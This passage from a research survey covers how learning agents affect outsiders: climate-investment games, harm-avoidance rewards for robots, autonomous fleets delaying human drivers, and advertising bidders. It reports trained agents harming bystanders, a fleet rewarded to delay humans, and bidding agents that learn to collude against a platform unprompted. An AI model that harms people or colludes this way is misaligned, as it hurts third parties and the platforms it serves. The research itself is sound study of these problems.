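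The researchers then trained PPO agents in the full game with ten random seeds, multiplying λ by different scaling factors. At the original factor of 1, even a green preference of 10 barely changed mitigation or wealth. At a factor of 70, greener investors led to clearly different behaviour and greater total wealth, and the pattern was similar but less distinct at 100. In a separate test with one company and one investor, where the company bears all the losses, mitigation rose sharply at a factor of about 30. This suggests that mitigation is hardly worthwhile below that factor, even for the group as a whole.

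The results at the original setting conflict with those of Hou and colleagues, who found that green investors made a difference. One likely reason is that they reused the same random draws for climate events throughout training, while the later experiments used new draws each time. Reusing draws makes the benefits of mitigation easier to learn.

The companies' lack of response to green investors is weak evidence that there was no dilemma. Investors who care about ESG scores should reward mitigation whether or not it is effective, so the companies may not have learned that it attracts capital. Stronger evidence is that the group was poorer when every company spent 0.5% of its capital on mitigation, the level that Hou and colleagues had treated as cooperation. Total wealth was then about 3,500, compared with about 4,000 for PPO agents.

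The factor of 70 also limits what the later results show about real climate policy. The original λ reflects an estimate that limiting warming to 1.5 °C would take $2.3 trillion of mitigation a year. The higher setting makes each dollar of mitigation 70 times as effective.

In this version of the game, the researchers tested opponent shaping, a family of methods in which agents learn to influence how others learn. Their algorithm, Advantage Alignment, adds a term to each agent's usual learning signal. The term multiplies an action's benefit to the other agents by how much better than expected the agent has recently been doing. This trains an agent to help the others when it has been doing better than expected and to hurt them when it has been doing worse, which resembles reciprocity.

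With no green investors, Advantage Alignment agents reached the highest total wealth of any group tested. They ended with the same climate risk as PPO agents but spent much less on mitigation. They spent mostly when the risk was rising, and they shared the cost. ESG scores may have encouraged overspending in the PPO groups with green investors, because the scores depend on the share of capital spent, not on how much the risk falls. Advantage Alignment still worked with up to ten agents, but PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards no longer found the best policies once there were more than two companies and two investors.

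Agents trained with Advantage Alignment had two benefits that real rival companies would lack. During training, each agent's updates used estimates of how its actions affected the others' returns. All the companies also shared one network, and all the investors shared another. The PPO agents had separate networks because sharing made their results worse.

### What the price-setter has to know and do

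According to Ng and colleagues, a Pigouvian tax needs an authority that can price the harm fairly accurately and make those who cause it pay. In the refinery example, if the authority charges $95 per ton instead of the correct $190, the refineries emit about 73,000 tons a day, around 2.6 times as much as they would at the correct price. The lower charge still achieves about 92% of the improvement in welfare, counting harm at its full cost, because it prevents the most wasteful production. But an authority that wants to keep emissions below a dangerous level would need a much better estimate, or a limit on emissions.

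The authority must also measure the harm itself. In InvestESG, real mitigation and greenwashing both raise a company's ESG score, so a company can collect the reward without lowering the risk. LOPT avoids this problem only because its planner can observe every action and reward.

Enforcement is easy in these simulations. In LOPT, the program changes an agent's reward, and the agent cannot refuse, hide its earnings or leave. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no fundamental way to impose such charges on powerful agents outside platforms designed for the purpose. Green investors don't need the power to impose charges because they use their own money, but their influence depends on how much they care and how much capital they control.

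Finally, the right price can change as the agents learn. LOPT's planner keeps adjusting its rates during training, but this also keeps changing the rewards the agents learn from. Hua and colleagues tested it with no more than five agents and acknowledge that a central planner needs a lot of computation. Helou's principal estimates its payments first and then relies on them, which would be risky if other learners could change what an action is worth to the agent. When a simulator can rerun events without one agent, as in the vehicle rewards described earlier, the designer can calculate that agent's effect on the others without training a planner to learn it.

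## Can agents learn to spare bystanders?

Most bystanders cannot tax the agents that harm them or pay those agents to stop. In the experiments below, the bystanders follow fixed routines, so they cannot adapt or retaliate. Their protection depends on how the designer trains the agents. AI safety researchers usually call such harm to bystanders a negative side effect.

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari et al.) trains only one agent, on the grounds that a robot often cannot compel people to cooperate with it. This also makes the results easier to interpret, because the effect of the reward is not mixed with the instability that can arise when several agents learn at once.

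### One agent and whoever comes next

In the main version, the learning agent finishes its task and leaves, and other agents then use the same space. At every step it receives α₁r₁, which is its own reward r₁ multiplied by the weight it puts on itself. At the last step it also receives a term for the others:

α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind, F(s′) measures how well others can expect to do from there, and α₂ is the caring coefficient for others. With α₁ = 1, α₂ is a welfare weight. The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want, so it considers several possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). V(s′) is the return that a later agent can expect from state s′. There are four main versions of F:

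- Average welfare: Σ P(V)V(s′).
- The worst-off: the lowest V(s′) among the possibilities.
- Loss relative to a baseline: Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the state in which the agent started.
- Continued ability to act: the probability that the next agent can still begin its task from s′.

The first three versions led to different behaviour in a test where six agents, including the learner, each wanted to play with a doll, and every step carried a penalty of 1. With average welfare, the learner left the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-off version, it chose the spot that minimised the longest walk. With the baseline version, it left the doll where it had found it, because any move would have hurt agent 6, and this version gives no reward for improvements on the starting state, so the other agents' gains could not offset that loss. Without any added term, the learner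 took the doll away with it.

A set of kitchen tests shows why the agent needs to know what others can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared their average-welfare reward with a method adapted from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), in which the agent considers how well it could do the later tasks itself. Each cell gives the extra steps for the learner, then for the next agent:

| Added to the learner's reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
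|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, impossible | 0, 0 |
| Its own ability to do the next task | 1, 0 | 1, impossible | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| The next agent's expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, the learner learned with either added term to close the fridge so that the food didn't spoil. In the peanut test, the next agent had an allergy that the learner did not share. A learner that considered only its own abilities wiped the kitchen but did not disinfect it, so the next agent could not cook. In the salt test, a tall learner using the same method put the salt on a shelf that the shorter next agent took longer to reach. In the cookie test, the learner with either term preheated an oven it did not need, which saved the next agent two steps.

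### What happens as the coefficient rises

In a preprint of the study, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also let two agents act at the same time, though the second still followed a fixed script. Both needed the only key to a factory. The learner's reward at each step now included α₂ times the second agent's reward:

| α₂ | What the learner does | Learner's return | Second agent's return | Total |
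|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The learner loses 1 by returning the key and spares the second agent a loss of 90, so a tiny coefficient is enough to make it return the key. With a coefficient above 1, the learner gives up 8 so that the other agent can gain 8, which leaves the total unchanged. In the version where the agents take turns, a high coefficient made the pair worse off, because the learner carried extra materials to the factory for its successor and lost more than the successor gained. The single learner did what its reward favoured, but that reward gave too much weight to the other agent's gains. The poor results of full weight in Clean Up had a different cause, probably credit assignment.

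Protecting one bystander can also burden another. In one test, an agent lost 20 whenever someone walked through its garden. With a coefficient of 1 for that agent, the learner walked around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it accepted a loss of 50 to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route.

In the fourth version, continued ability to act, the learner's behavior also changed in steps as the coefficient rose. The learner had to return a key that one of five agents would need next, and some agents could not enter some rooms. With a coefficient of 1, it left the key where two agents could reach it. With a coefficient of 5, it walked farther and left the key where four could reach it, and with 25 it walked farther still, to a place all five could reach.

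The term for others is added only when the learner finishes, so if that term would be a large penalty, it may learn never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under average welfare if there is no discounting, the learner's own reward is negative at every step and some policy always finishes.

### Harm that no robot causes alone

A single learner's reward cannot deal with harm that depends on what several robots do together. One warehouse robot with a large shelf may fit through a corridor without bothering anyone, while several at once block it for human workers. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study robots whose tasks are otherwise independent. Their method, RECON, has four steps:

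1. Each robot works out the best policy for its own task.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty for the harm these policies cause together.
3. A second program divides the penalty among the robots.
4. The robots plan again, using their shares of the penalty to choose among policies that are equally good for their tasks.

The third step is a form of credit assignment. SafeDiSTL divided a joint cost by the strength of each agent's influence. RECON instead compares the actual penalty with the lowest penalty that would have resulted if one robot had been different in some relevant way, such as carrying a shelf of another size, while everything else stayed the same. Robot i's blame score is

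bᵢ = ½(highest possible penalty + actual penalty − lowest penalty robot i could have brought about)

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) Each robot then receives a share of the actual penalty in proportion to its score.

Suppose three robots are in a corridor, two with large shelves and one with a small shelf, and the joint penalty is 8. With only one large shelf it would be 5, and with three it would be 9, the maximum. If either robot with a large shelf had carried a small one, the penalty would have been 3 lower, so each has a score of ½(9 + 3) = 6. If the third robot had carried a large shelf, the penalty would have been 1 higher, so its score is ½(9 − 1) = 4. The robots' shares of the penalty are therefore 3, 3 and 2. The third robot's share is smaller than under an equal split, but it still bears a quarter of the penalty even though carrying a large shelf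 instead would have increased the total.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in three simulated settings: underwater robots carrying chemical samples near coral, kitchen robots that had to keep food away from garbage bins, and the warehouse. In teams of 25, they changed the policies of between 10% and 100% of the robots, starting with those assigned the most blame. Changing only some of the robots was enough to reduce the harm, so they changed half in later tests, with teams of up to 100. RECON reduced the penalty more than the alternatives in all three settings, though they report the size of the reductions only in charts.

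On a course where some harm was unavoidable, 40.3% of the states that two physical robots encountered were harmful before their policies changed, and 10.3% were harmful afterwards. The robots used a version of RECON that also learned to predict penalties in new situations. This prediction matters because the original shares describe the harm from the old policies, and when several robots change their behaviour together, they can cause harm in situations that the monitor has not yet assessed.

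A multi-robot adaptation of the "Be Considerate" reward, at 46.8%, did worse than no protection. Rustagi and Saisubramanian suggest that each robot became less cautious because its penalty was reduced. This result is only weak evidence about the original method, which was designed for one learner.

### Putting the task first

In some of these tests, harm remained even when every robot changed its policy, because RECON ranks the task above reducing harm. Under this lexicographic ordering, harm affects the choice only between policies that do the task equally well. If the fastest route blocks a worker and a route one step longer does not, the robot takes the fastest route.

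Slack relaxes this ordering. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, let a single agent give up at most δ of its expected task reward in order to reduce harm. Using R for task reward and C for harm, the agent first finds R*, the highest task reward it can earn, and then solves

minimise C subject to R ≥ R* − δ

*Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022) uses this equivalence to solve such rankings as a series of constrained problems. Slack therefore works like the limits described earlier, except that it caps the loss of reward and minimises harm.

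In the example of the two agents and the bystander, an agent gives up 3 by choosing the clean action, so it always chooses that action when the slack is 3. With a slack of 1, it can choose the clean action a third of the time, which lowers the expected harm to the bystander from 4 to about 2.7. But an agent that must always make the same choice keeps choosing the dirty action until the slack reaches 3. A small slack can therefore have no effect, and a very large one may let the agent abandon its task.

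The usual way of applying slack makes this worse. It gives each state an allowance of (1 − γ)δ and rules out any action whose cost exceeds it. With γ = 0.95 and a total slack of δ = 10, the allowance is 0.5, so the agent cannot make even one detour with a cost of 1. Miura and colleagues note that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

Saisubramanian and colleagues find the smallest slack that prevents all harm by removing every harmful action, solving the task again and measuring how much reward the agent loses. In their tests, this loss was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task. No amount of slack can keep a rug clean if it covers the whole floor and the agent must push a box across it. In such cases, they suggest that a person could change the environment, for example by moving the rug.

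*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends slack to teams of four to seven agents. Each agent first discards the actions that would reduce its task reward too much. Neighbouring agents then exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the lowest expected penalty, so they do not need to assign each agent a share of the penalty.

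In one test, robots made loud noise if they pushed boxes at the same time on certain floors. With six robots, coordination removed about 60% of the harm, and the robots kept at least 90% of their task value. Robots that split the penalty equally and learned separately removed about 50% and gave up more task reward. The largest reduction, 90%, came with seven robots on larger grids, but they used an average of 36% of their slack (the task value they were allowed to lose), compared with less than 3% for six robots. Rustagi and Saisubramanian object that this kind of coordination becomes intractable in large teams.

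### Can a large enough gain buy the harm?

An agent trained with a caring coefficient can still harm a bystander if its own gain is large enough. In the factory test, the learner left the other agent 90 worse off to save itself one step when the coefficient α₂ was below 1/90. A higher coefficient only raises the gain needed to outweigh the harm. The baseline version stops improvements for one bystander from offsetting another's loss, but the learner's own reward can still outweigh that loss.

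Lexicographic ordering puts the task ahead of avoiding harm, so without slack, any gain in the task, however small, justifies any amount of harm. With a slack of 1 in the two-agent example, the agent behaves the same way whether a dirty action does 4 or 4,000 units of harm to the bystander. It can also sacrifice too much task performance to prevent trivial harm, because it will use all its slack for even a slight reduction in harm, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. Both they and Choudhury and colleagues restrict their methods to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic. This restriction is essential, because for a catastrophic harm the designer would need a limit on the harm itself.

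### Who lists the harms?

RECON's monitor needs a model of the harm and its penalty. The designer can supply this model, or the monitor can learn it from people. Choudhury and colleagues simulate a person who approves or rejects the robots' joint actions, then train a classifier to predict the person's answers in new situations. They assume the person makes no mistakes.

Saisubramanian and colleagues found that an agent learned little about minor harms from a person who objected only to severe ones. Demonstrations gave it no information about places the demonstrator never visited. Correcting the agent as it worked required fewer samples, but somebody had to watch it constantly. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) tries to reduce the human effort by letting a robot choose where to ask for feedback and in what form, and request detailed answers only where they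 are most useful.

More feedback cannot help if the agent's description of the world omits the relevant feature. In one test, the agent's state recorded whether it was pushing a box but not what kind of floor it was on, so the agent could not connect the penalties to the rug and was worse at avoiding harm.

With a caring coefficient, the designer does not have to list harmful events. Nobody had to write a rule about open fridges, because the next agent's expected return already reflected the spoiled food. But the designer must still specify who might be affected and what they value, and put their rewards on a comparable scale. Most of the experiments assumed that the learner knew the others' value functions exactly. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that if those functions are wrong, the learner's attempts to help can do harm.

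A less demanding approach protects people's ability to act without requiring the agent to guess what they want. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures this ability by empowerment, the amount of information that an agent's actions carry about its later state. Empowerment is high if different actions lead to different states, and zero if every action leads to the same one.

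Yang and colleagues trained assistants to help one user in a small grid while a bystander pursued its own goal. Some assistants learned to increase the user's empowerment, and others to help the user reach an inferred goal. Across 400 layouts and four sets of assistant abilities, the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps produced both extremes, 27% when they maximised the user's empowerment and 96% when they pursued the user's inferred goal.

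The comparison with a random assistant also counts some failures to help as harm. In one layout, the bystander started trapped behind a box, and the trained assistant left the bystander there. A random assistant that can move any box will sometimes free the bystander by accident.

In a preliminary test on other layouts, Yang and colleagues gave the bystander's empowerment the same weight as the user's. Of the 106 layouts where an assistant trained only for the user had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The empowerment measure used in these tests also misses many harms, because it covers only where the bystander can be three steps later. An assistant could ruin the bystander's food or fill the room with noise without changing the bystander's measured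 empowerment.

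## What do learning vehicle fleets do to human drivers?

In traffic studies, the outsiders are simulated human drivers, whose journeys can take longer when a fleet of autonomous vehicles learns to use the same roads. Researchers model the problem as a congestion game. Each driver picks a route to minimize their total travel time, and the time each road takes rises or stays the same as more drivers use it. Congestion games are potential games, so they always have a Nash equilibrium in which each driver sticks to one route, as Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) note in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*.

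At an equilibrium, no single driver can arrive sooner by switching routes, but total travel time can still be far from its minimum. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a highway that always takes 20 minutes and a shortcut that takes 0.2 minutes for every car on it. All 100 take the shortcut, which then takes 20 minutes, for a total of 2,000 minutes. If half of them used the highway, the shortcut would take 10 minutes and the total would drop to 1,500. Nobody's journey would be longer, but the arrangement wouldn't last, because any driver on the highway could save almost 10 minutes by switching.

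Even a new road can make traffic slower. In the classic version of Braess's paradox, 200 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one wide road that always takes an hour and one narrow road that takes an hour if all 200 use it, and proportionally less if fewer do. The drivers split evenly and need an hour and a half each. A new link then lets them take both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road never takes longer than a wide one, so everyone switches and needs two hours. Their total travel time rises from 300 hours to 400, although it would still be 300 if they all ignored the link. Michailidis and colleagues note that researchers have observed the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

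### One town, six rewards

Akman and colleagues trained a simulated fleet on the road network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The simulation had 1,200 drivers, who travelled from two origins to two destinations, with three routes for each of the four trips. After 1,000 days, autonomous vehicles replaced 377 of the drivers. Each vehicle had its own neural network, which learned by deep Q-learning to estimate the value of each route. Before choosing a route, the vehicle received a summary of the routes taken by drivers who had left on the same trip in the previous five minutes.

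The table compares travel times just before the fleet arrived with those at the end of the simulation, after human drivers had 2,000 days to adapt. Positive figures mean travel times fell.

| Fleet's reward | Fleet | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | +4.57% | −0.70% | +0.96% |
| Collaborative (own time and the fleet's) | +4.28% | −0.71% | +0.86% |
| Competitive (own time, minus the humans') | +4.59% | −0.75% | +0.93% |
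| Social (own time and everyone's) | +4.21% | −0.66% | +0.87% |
| Altruistic (everyone's time only) | −23.06% | +0.27% | −7.06% |
| Malicious (longer times for humans) | −36.29% | −5.43% | −15.12% |

The first four rewards had almost the same effect. Human drivers lost only 0.04 percentage points less under the social reward than under the selfish one, averaged over just three runs. On the trip that Akman and colleagues examined most closely, all four fleets crowded onto the best routes and pushed a few human drivers onto the worst one. The social reward probably made so little difference because of the averaging described earlier.

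The altruistic fleet did badly even by its own reward. Average travel time rose by 7%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if the fleet's vehicles had kept their predecessors' routes. The problem was therefore probably weak credit assignment, as with full weight in Clean Up. Akman and colleagues also report that this fleet's reward improved less steadily during training than any other's.

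The malicious fleet used the longest route more than the other fleets. That route has priority at a junction near the destination, so vehicles on it can hold up traffic that has to give way. The fleet harmed human drivers more effectively once those drivers started to adapt, though its own journeys became 36% longer.

The averages also hide large differences between trips. With every reward, human drivers lost time on some trips but lost none or even gained time on others. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among a fleet's own passengers. In simulations based on taxi records from Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco, delays depended on where a trip began, even among trips of similar length, and the differences grew as demand increased. A small average loss for human drivers could likewise mean a large loss for those in one neighbourhood.

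### Counting the delay one vehicle causes

The reward −eᵢ − βmᵢ, introduced earlier, measures more precisely what a vehicle does to others. Here eᵢ is the vehicle's own travel time, mᵢ is its marginal cost (the time everyone else would save if it stayed off the road), and β is the weight on that cost. When all 100 drivers are on the shortcut, each adds 0.2 minutes to the journeys of 99 others, a marginal cost of 19.8 minutes. A driver on the highway delays nobody. If every driver followed this reward perfectly, traffic would settle as follows:

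| β | Cars on the shortcut | Minutes on the shortcut | Total minutes, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20.0 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 91 | 18.2 | 1,836 |
| 0.2 | 83 | 16.6 | 1,718 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 13.4 | 1,558 |
| 1 | 50 | 10.0 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 17 | 3.4 | 1,718 |

A weight of only 0.1 achieves a third of the possible saving. The total keeps falling until β reaches 1, where other people's minutes count as much as the driver's own. Only a much larger weight leaves the shortcut too empty. (A toll equal to the marginal cost would have the same effect as β = 1, like the Pigouvian taxes described earlier.)

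In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) first tested such a term where drivers had no conflict of interest. Their 22 drivers chose between a short route, where they had to give way at a junction, and a slightly longer one, where they had priority. The network was designed so that everybody taking the short route was both the equilibrium and the choice with the lowest total travel time. The human drivers learned this in 200 days. Ten of them then switched to autonomous vehicles, which had to learn the choice again.

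Selfish vehicles did not reliably learn to take the shorter route. Some kept taking the longer one and held up the drivers who had to give way to them. With deep Q-learning and fixed traffic conditions, the fleet's travel time averaged 64.1 seconds and human drivers' averaged 70.3. These times fell to 59.2 and 51.7 seconds when the reward included the marginal cost to all drivers, and to 56.8 and 50.9 when it included only the marginal cost to other fleet vehicles. Human drivers benefited just as much from the reward that left them out, because the same route was best for everyone.

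The researchers checked all 1,024 combinations of routes for the ten vehicles to see whether the social term had changed the game. For every β they tested from 0 to 100, the only equilibrium was still for all ten to take the short route. The term had made that equilibrium easier to learn. But their proof holds only if any switch that benefits the driver also benefits the other drivers overall. In the highway example, a driver who switches to the shortcut saves time but slows everyone else down, so the equilibrium changes with β. The researchers acknowledge that cases like theirs are rare.

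Another test used a network based on the town of Saint-Arnoult, where the two goals differ. Ten of 111 travellers became autonomous vehicles and trained for 300 days. With the cost to all drivers in the reward, the fleet's combined travel time fell by about 7 seconds, or 0.4%, roughly what one of its vehicles saved. The total for all 111 travellers fell by 5 seconds out of more than 27,000, less than the spread between runs, so the other 101 travellers lost about 2 seconds in total. The test was too small and too short to show whether including the cost to all drivers helps human drivers when interests conflict.

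### Ingolstadt and Provins

In October 2026, Psarou and colleagues published a much larger test on two real road networks. The network from Ingolstadt, Germany, carried 1,035 vehicles between 306 origin-destination pairs, and the one from Provins, France, carried 523 vehicles between 517 pairs. Each driver could choose from four routes.

Human drivers learned their routes for 300 days. Some of them then switched to autonomous vehicles, which kept the same departure times, destinations and route options. From then on, the remaining human drivers picked routes with fixed probabilities.

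Each autonomous vehicle learned separately with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that makes choices more likely when they bring high rewards. The vehicles trained for 10,000 simulated days, or more than 27 years of daily commuting, followed by 100 test days without further learning. The researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. In the simulator, which Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) describe in *RouteRL*, autonomous vehicles accelerate and keep their distance just as human-driven cars do, so any difference in travel time comes from the choice of routes.

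Computing marginal cost takes a lot of processing because the program has to rerun the whole day once for each autonomous vehicle. With about 414 of them in Ingolstadt, training required 4.14 million extra simulations. Giving the social term to only part of the fleet can reduce that number.

These results are for Ingolstadt with 40% autonomous vehicles, compared with travel times before the fleet arrived. Positive figures again mean shorter journeys, and the ranges are standard deviations across the seeds.

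| Fleet's reward | Human drivers | Fleet | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (β = 0) | −1.66% ± 0.19 | +3.74% ± 0.75 | +0.50% ± 0.41 |
| With marginal cost (β = 0.1) | −1.06% ± 0.17 | +3.79% ± 0.71 | +0.88% ± 0.39 |

The social term removed 36% of the human drivers' loss, an improvement of 0.60 points. This is the strongest of the three results because it is more than three times the spread between seeds. The overall gain rose by 0.38 points, about as much as its own spread. The fleet gained only 0.05 points, and its results varied by about 0.7, so it is safer to say that helping human drivers did not noticeably slow the fleet down than to conclude, as Psarou and colleagues do, that autonomous vehicles also benefit from behaving socially.

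Raising β to 0.2 gained human drivers only another 0.1 points, which still left them about 1% worse off than before the fleet arrived. The fleet's gain fell by 1.3 points, to about 2.5%, and the overall gain fell by 0.5 points, to slightly less than under selfish routing. Since human drivers made up 60% of the traffic, the fleet lost roughly nine minutes for every minute human drivers gained. At β = 0.5, fleet vehicles did worse than the average driver.

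In Provins, a weight of β = 0.1 also shortened journeys for both the fleet and human drivers compared with selfish routing. Larger weights helped human drivers more, but at β = 1 both the fleet and traffic as a whole did worse. The best weight therefore differs between cities, and a designer would have to find it by experiment.

### Why more weight made traffic worse

The decline at β = 0.2 is puzzling because the reward still gave another driver's minute only a fifth of the weight of the vehicle's own. In the highway example, total travel time keeps falling until β reaches 1. The same reasoning applies in a real network with fixed human routes. At β = 1, a vehicle that changes route changes its own reward by exactly as much as it changes everybody's total travel time, so the best possible set of fleet routes is an equilibrium. Psarou and colleagues do not explain why the experiments turned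 out differently, but learning difficulties are a likely reason.

One difficulty is that marginal cost is noisy. Removing a single car from a detailed traffic simulation can slightly change who reaches a junction first, and the effects can spread. Marginal cost adds up these small changes over 1,034 other vehicles. If each change has an independent random part with a variance of 1, and the vehicle's own travel time also has a variance of 1, the reward has a variance of about 11 at β = 0.1, 42 at β = 0.2 and 260 at β = 0.5. A vehicle would then need almost four times as many days at β = 0.2 as at β = 0.1 to learn which route is faster for itself.

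The true figures are probably lower, because a car hardly affects traffic on the other side of town. But this explanation fits the results. A larger β also magnifies the useful information about other drivers, so vehicles can still learn to avoid delaying them while getting worse at choosing fast routes for themselves. In Ingolstadt, human drivers gained slightly and the fleet lost a lot. Learning routes is hard for these algorithms even without a social term. In *URB* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the Provins network, leading multi-agent algorithms rarely outperformed human drivers on city networks.

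A second difficulty is that many vehicles learn at once, while each marginal cost is calculated as if only one vehicle changes route. When all 100 drivers are on the shortcut and β is 1, each would do better to leave. If they all leave together, the highway carries everyone and the total is 2,000 minutes again. Gradual learning reduces such swings, but a larger β gives every vehicle a stronger incentive to make the same switch.

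A larger weight can also make bad traffic patterns more stable. A selfish driver leaves a slow route as soon as a faster one is available, while a considerate driver may stay to avoid delaying others, even if everyone would gain from several drivers switching together. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies this effect in games where travel times rise linearly with traffic. As β rises from 0 to 1, the upper bound on total travel time rises from 2.5 to 3 times the minimum in the worst equilibrium and falls from 2 to 1 times the minimum in the best. Between weights of 0.1 and 0.2, however, the worst case rises only from 2.57 to 2.64, so this effect seems unlikely to explain much of the decline in Ingolstadt.

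### When human drivers respond

Keeping human routes fixed makes the fleet's task easier, because only the other autonomous vehicles change their behaviour during training. It also leaves out how human drivers would respond after deployment, when they notice that some roads have become faster. In Csömör, where human drivers could respond, they still lost about 0.7% to a selfish fleet.

Their response can also undo the benefits of a considerate fleet. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) proved that a mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic can produce more congestion than selfish traffic alone. An example with three roads shows how. A fleet of 50 vehicles and 50 human drivers share a central road, where the travel time is 0.2 minutes multiplied by the number of cars using it. The fleet can also use a back road that always takes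 19 minutes, and the human drivers can use a bypass that always takes 10.

If everyone is selfish, the fleet can fill the central road while the human drivers take the bypass. Each journey then takes 10 minutes, for a total of 1,000 minutes. If the fleet instead learns with β = 1, each vehicle on the central road counts its own 10 minutes plus the 0.2 minutes it adds to each of 49 other journeys. That comes to 19.8 minutes, compared with 19 for the back road. If the human drivers never change routes, only two or three vehicles move to the back road, and the total falls by about a minute.

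If the human drivers can respond, they take the places that the fleet gives up. The central road fills again, more fleet vehicles leave, and this repeats until the whole fleet is on the back road. Each human driver still needs 10 minutes, but each fleet vehicle now needs 19, and the total travel time has risen to 1,450 minutes. A test with fixed human routes would have shown a small improvement.

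Brown's bound on the increase is 50% when travel times rise linearly and traffic is half altruistic and half selfish. With 40% altruistic traffic, as in the Ingolstadt experiment, it is 40%. The bound is higher where delays grow more steeply with traffic. These are worst cases for fully altruistic vehicles, so they do not predict the effect of a fleet with β = 0.1. The harm also depends on the road network. Brown cites earlier work showing that altruistic traffic always helps when all drivers can choose among the same parallel roads. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for broader conditions that guarantee it helps.

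### Limits on the time drivers lose

None of the three fleet studies limited how much time human drivers could lose. Transport planners have long considered related limits. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) surveys methods that minimise total travel time while capping the extra distance or time for any driver. These caps often rely on a fixed estimate of how long each route takes. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) considers a cap based on the travel times drivers actually experience, but notes that the resulting problem is generally intractable to solve directly. In both approaches, a central planner assigns everyone's routes, so there is no learning fleet and no separate group of human drivers.

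Researchers have also trained traffic controllers under limits, but for other purposes. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) restricts how traffic lights behave, including when they may skip a green light. In the experiment described earlier, Zheng and colleagues limited the number of vehicles in a central region, and much of the waiting moved outside it.

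A designer could add a limit on human drivers' losses to the Ingolstadt experiment without running more simulations, because the reruns already measure how much each autonomous vehicle delays every other driver. If hᵢ is the part of vehicle i's marginal cost that falls on human drivers, the reward could be −eᵢ − λhᵢ. The multiplier λ would rise whenever human drivers' average travel time exceeded what it was before the fleet arrived.

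The fleet could meet such a limit, at least approximately, by choosing routes with the same probabilities as the drivers it replaced, but it would then gain nothing. It is uncertain whether the fleet could meet the limit and keep most of its advantage. At β = 0.2, it had already lost about a third of its gain, and human drivers were still about 1% behind. A rising multiplier could cause the same learning problems as a larger β. A limit on the average would also allow drivers in one part of the city to lose a lot of time, as long as others gained enough to offset the loss.

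## When does cooperation become collusion against an outsider?

In the traffic experiments, vehicles delayed human drivers as a by-product of looking for faster routes. Bidding agents in an advertising auction can gain more directly at an outsider's expense, because whatever they save on an ad is money the platform doesn't receive. Cooperating to save money this way is collusion because it benefits the trained agents at the platform's expense.

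Platforms sell advertising space one impression at a time. An impression is one display of an ad to one user. Many platforms use a form of second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose two advertisers value an impression at 10 and 6, and bid those amounts. The first wins, pays 6 and gains 4. In a single auction, no other bid does better for a selfish bidder than its true value, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays.

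The losing bid sets the price. A selfish loser gains nothing by lowering its bid, since only the winner would save money, but two bidders with a team reward do gain. If the losing bidder bids 0, the other still wins the ad and pays nothing, so the pair keeps the full 10 and the platform loses the 6 it would have received.

### Two bidders on one team

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2021), most of whom worked at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, showed that agents can learn to collude against an outsider without being instructed to. Their paper, *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising*, presents a method called MAAB. In a small simulation, two agents each had a budget for a series of auctions. Each saw its remaining budget, the value of the current impression and the time left, and learned what to bid by deep Q-learning. The reward was the value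 of the impressions won. Payments did not reduce it directly, but they left the agents less to spend later.

With the largest budget, and three ways of dividing it between the agents, the results were:

| | Selfish reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Value won by the two agents | 56–58 | 64 |
| Platform revenue | 69–85 | 26–30 |

The team reward raised the value won by 10% to 14% and cut the platform's revenue by 58% to 69%.

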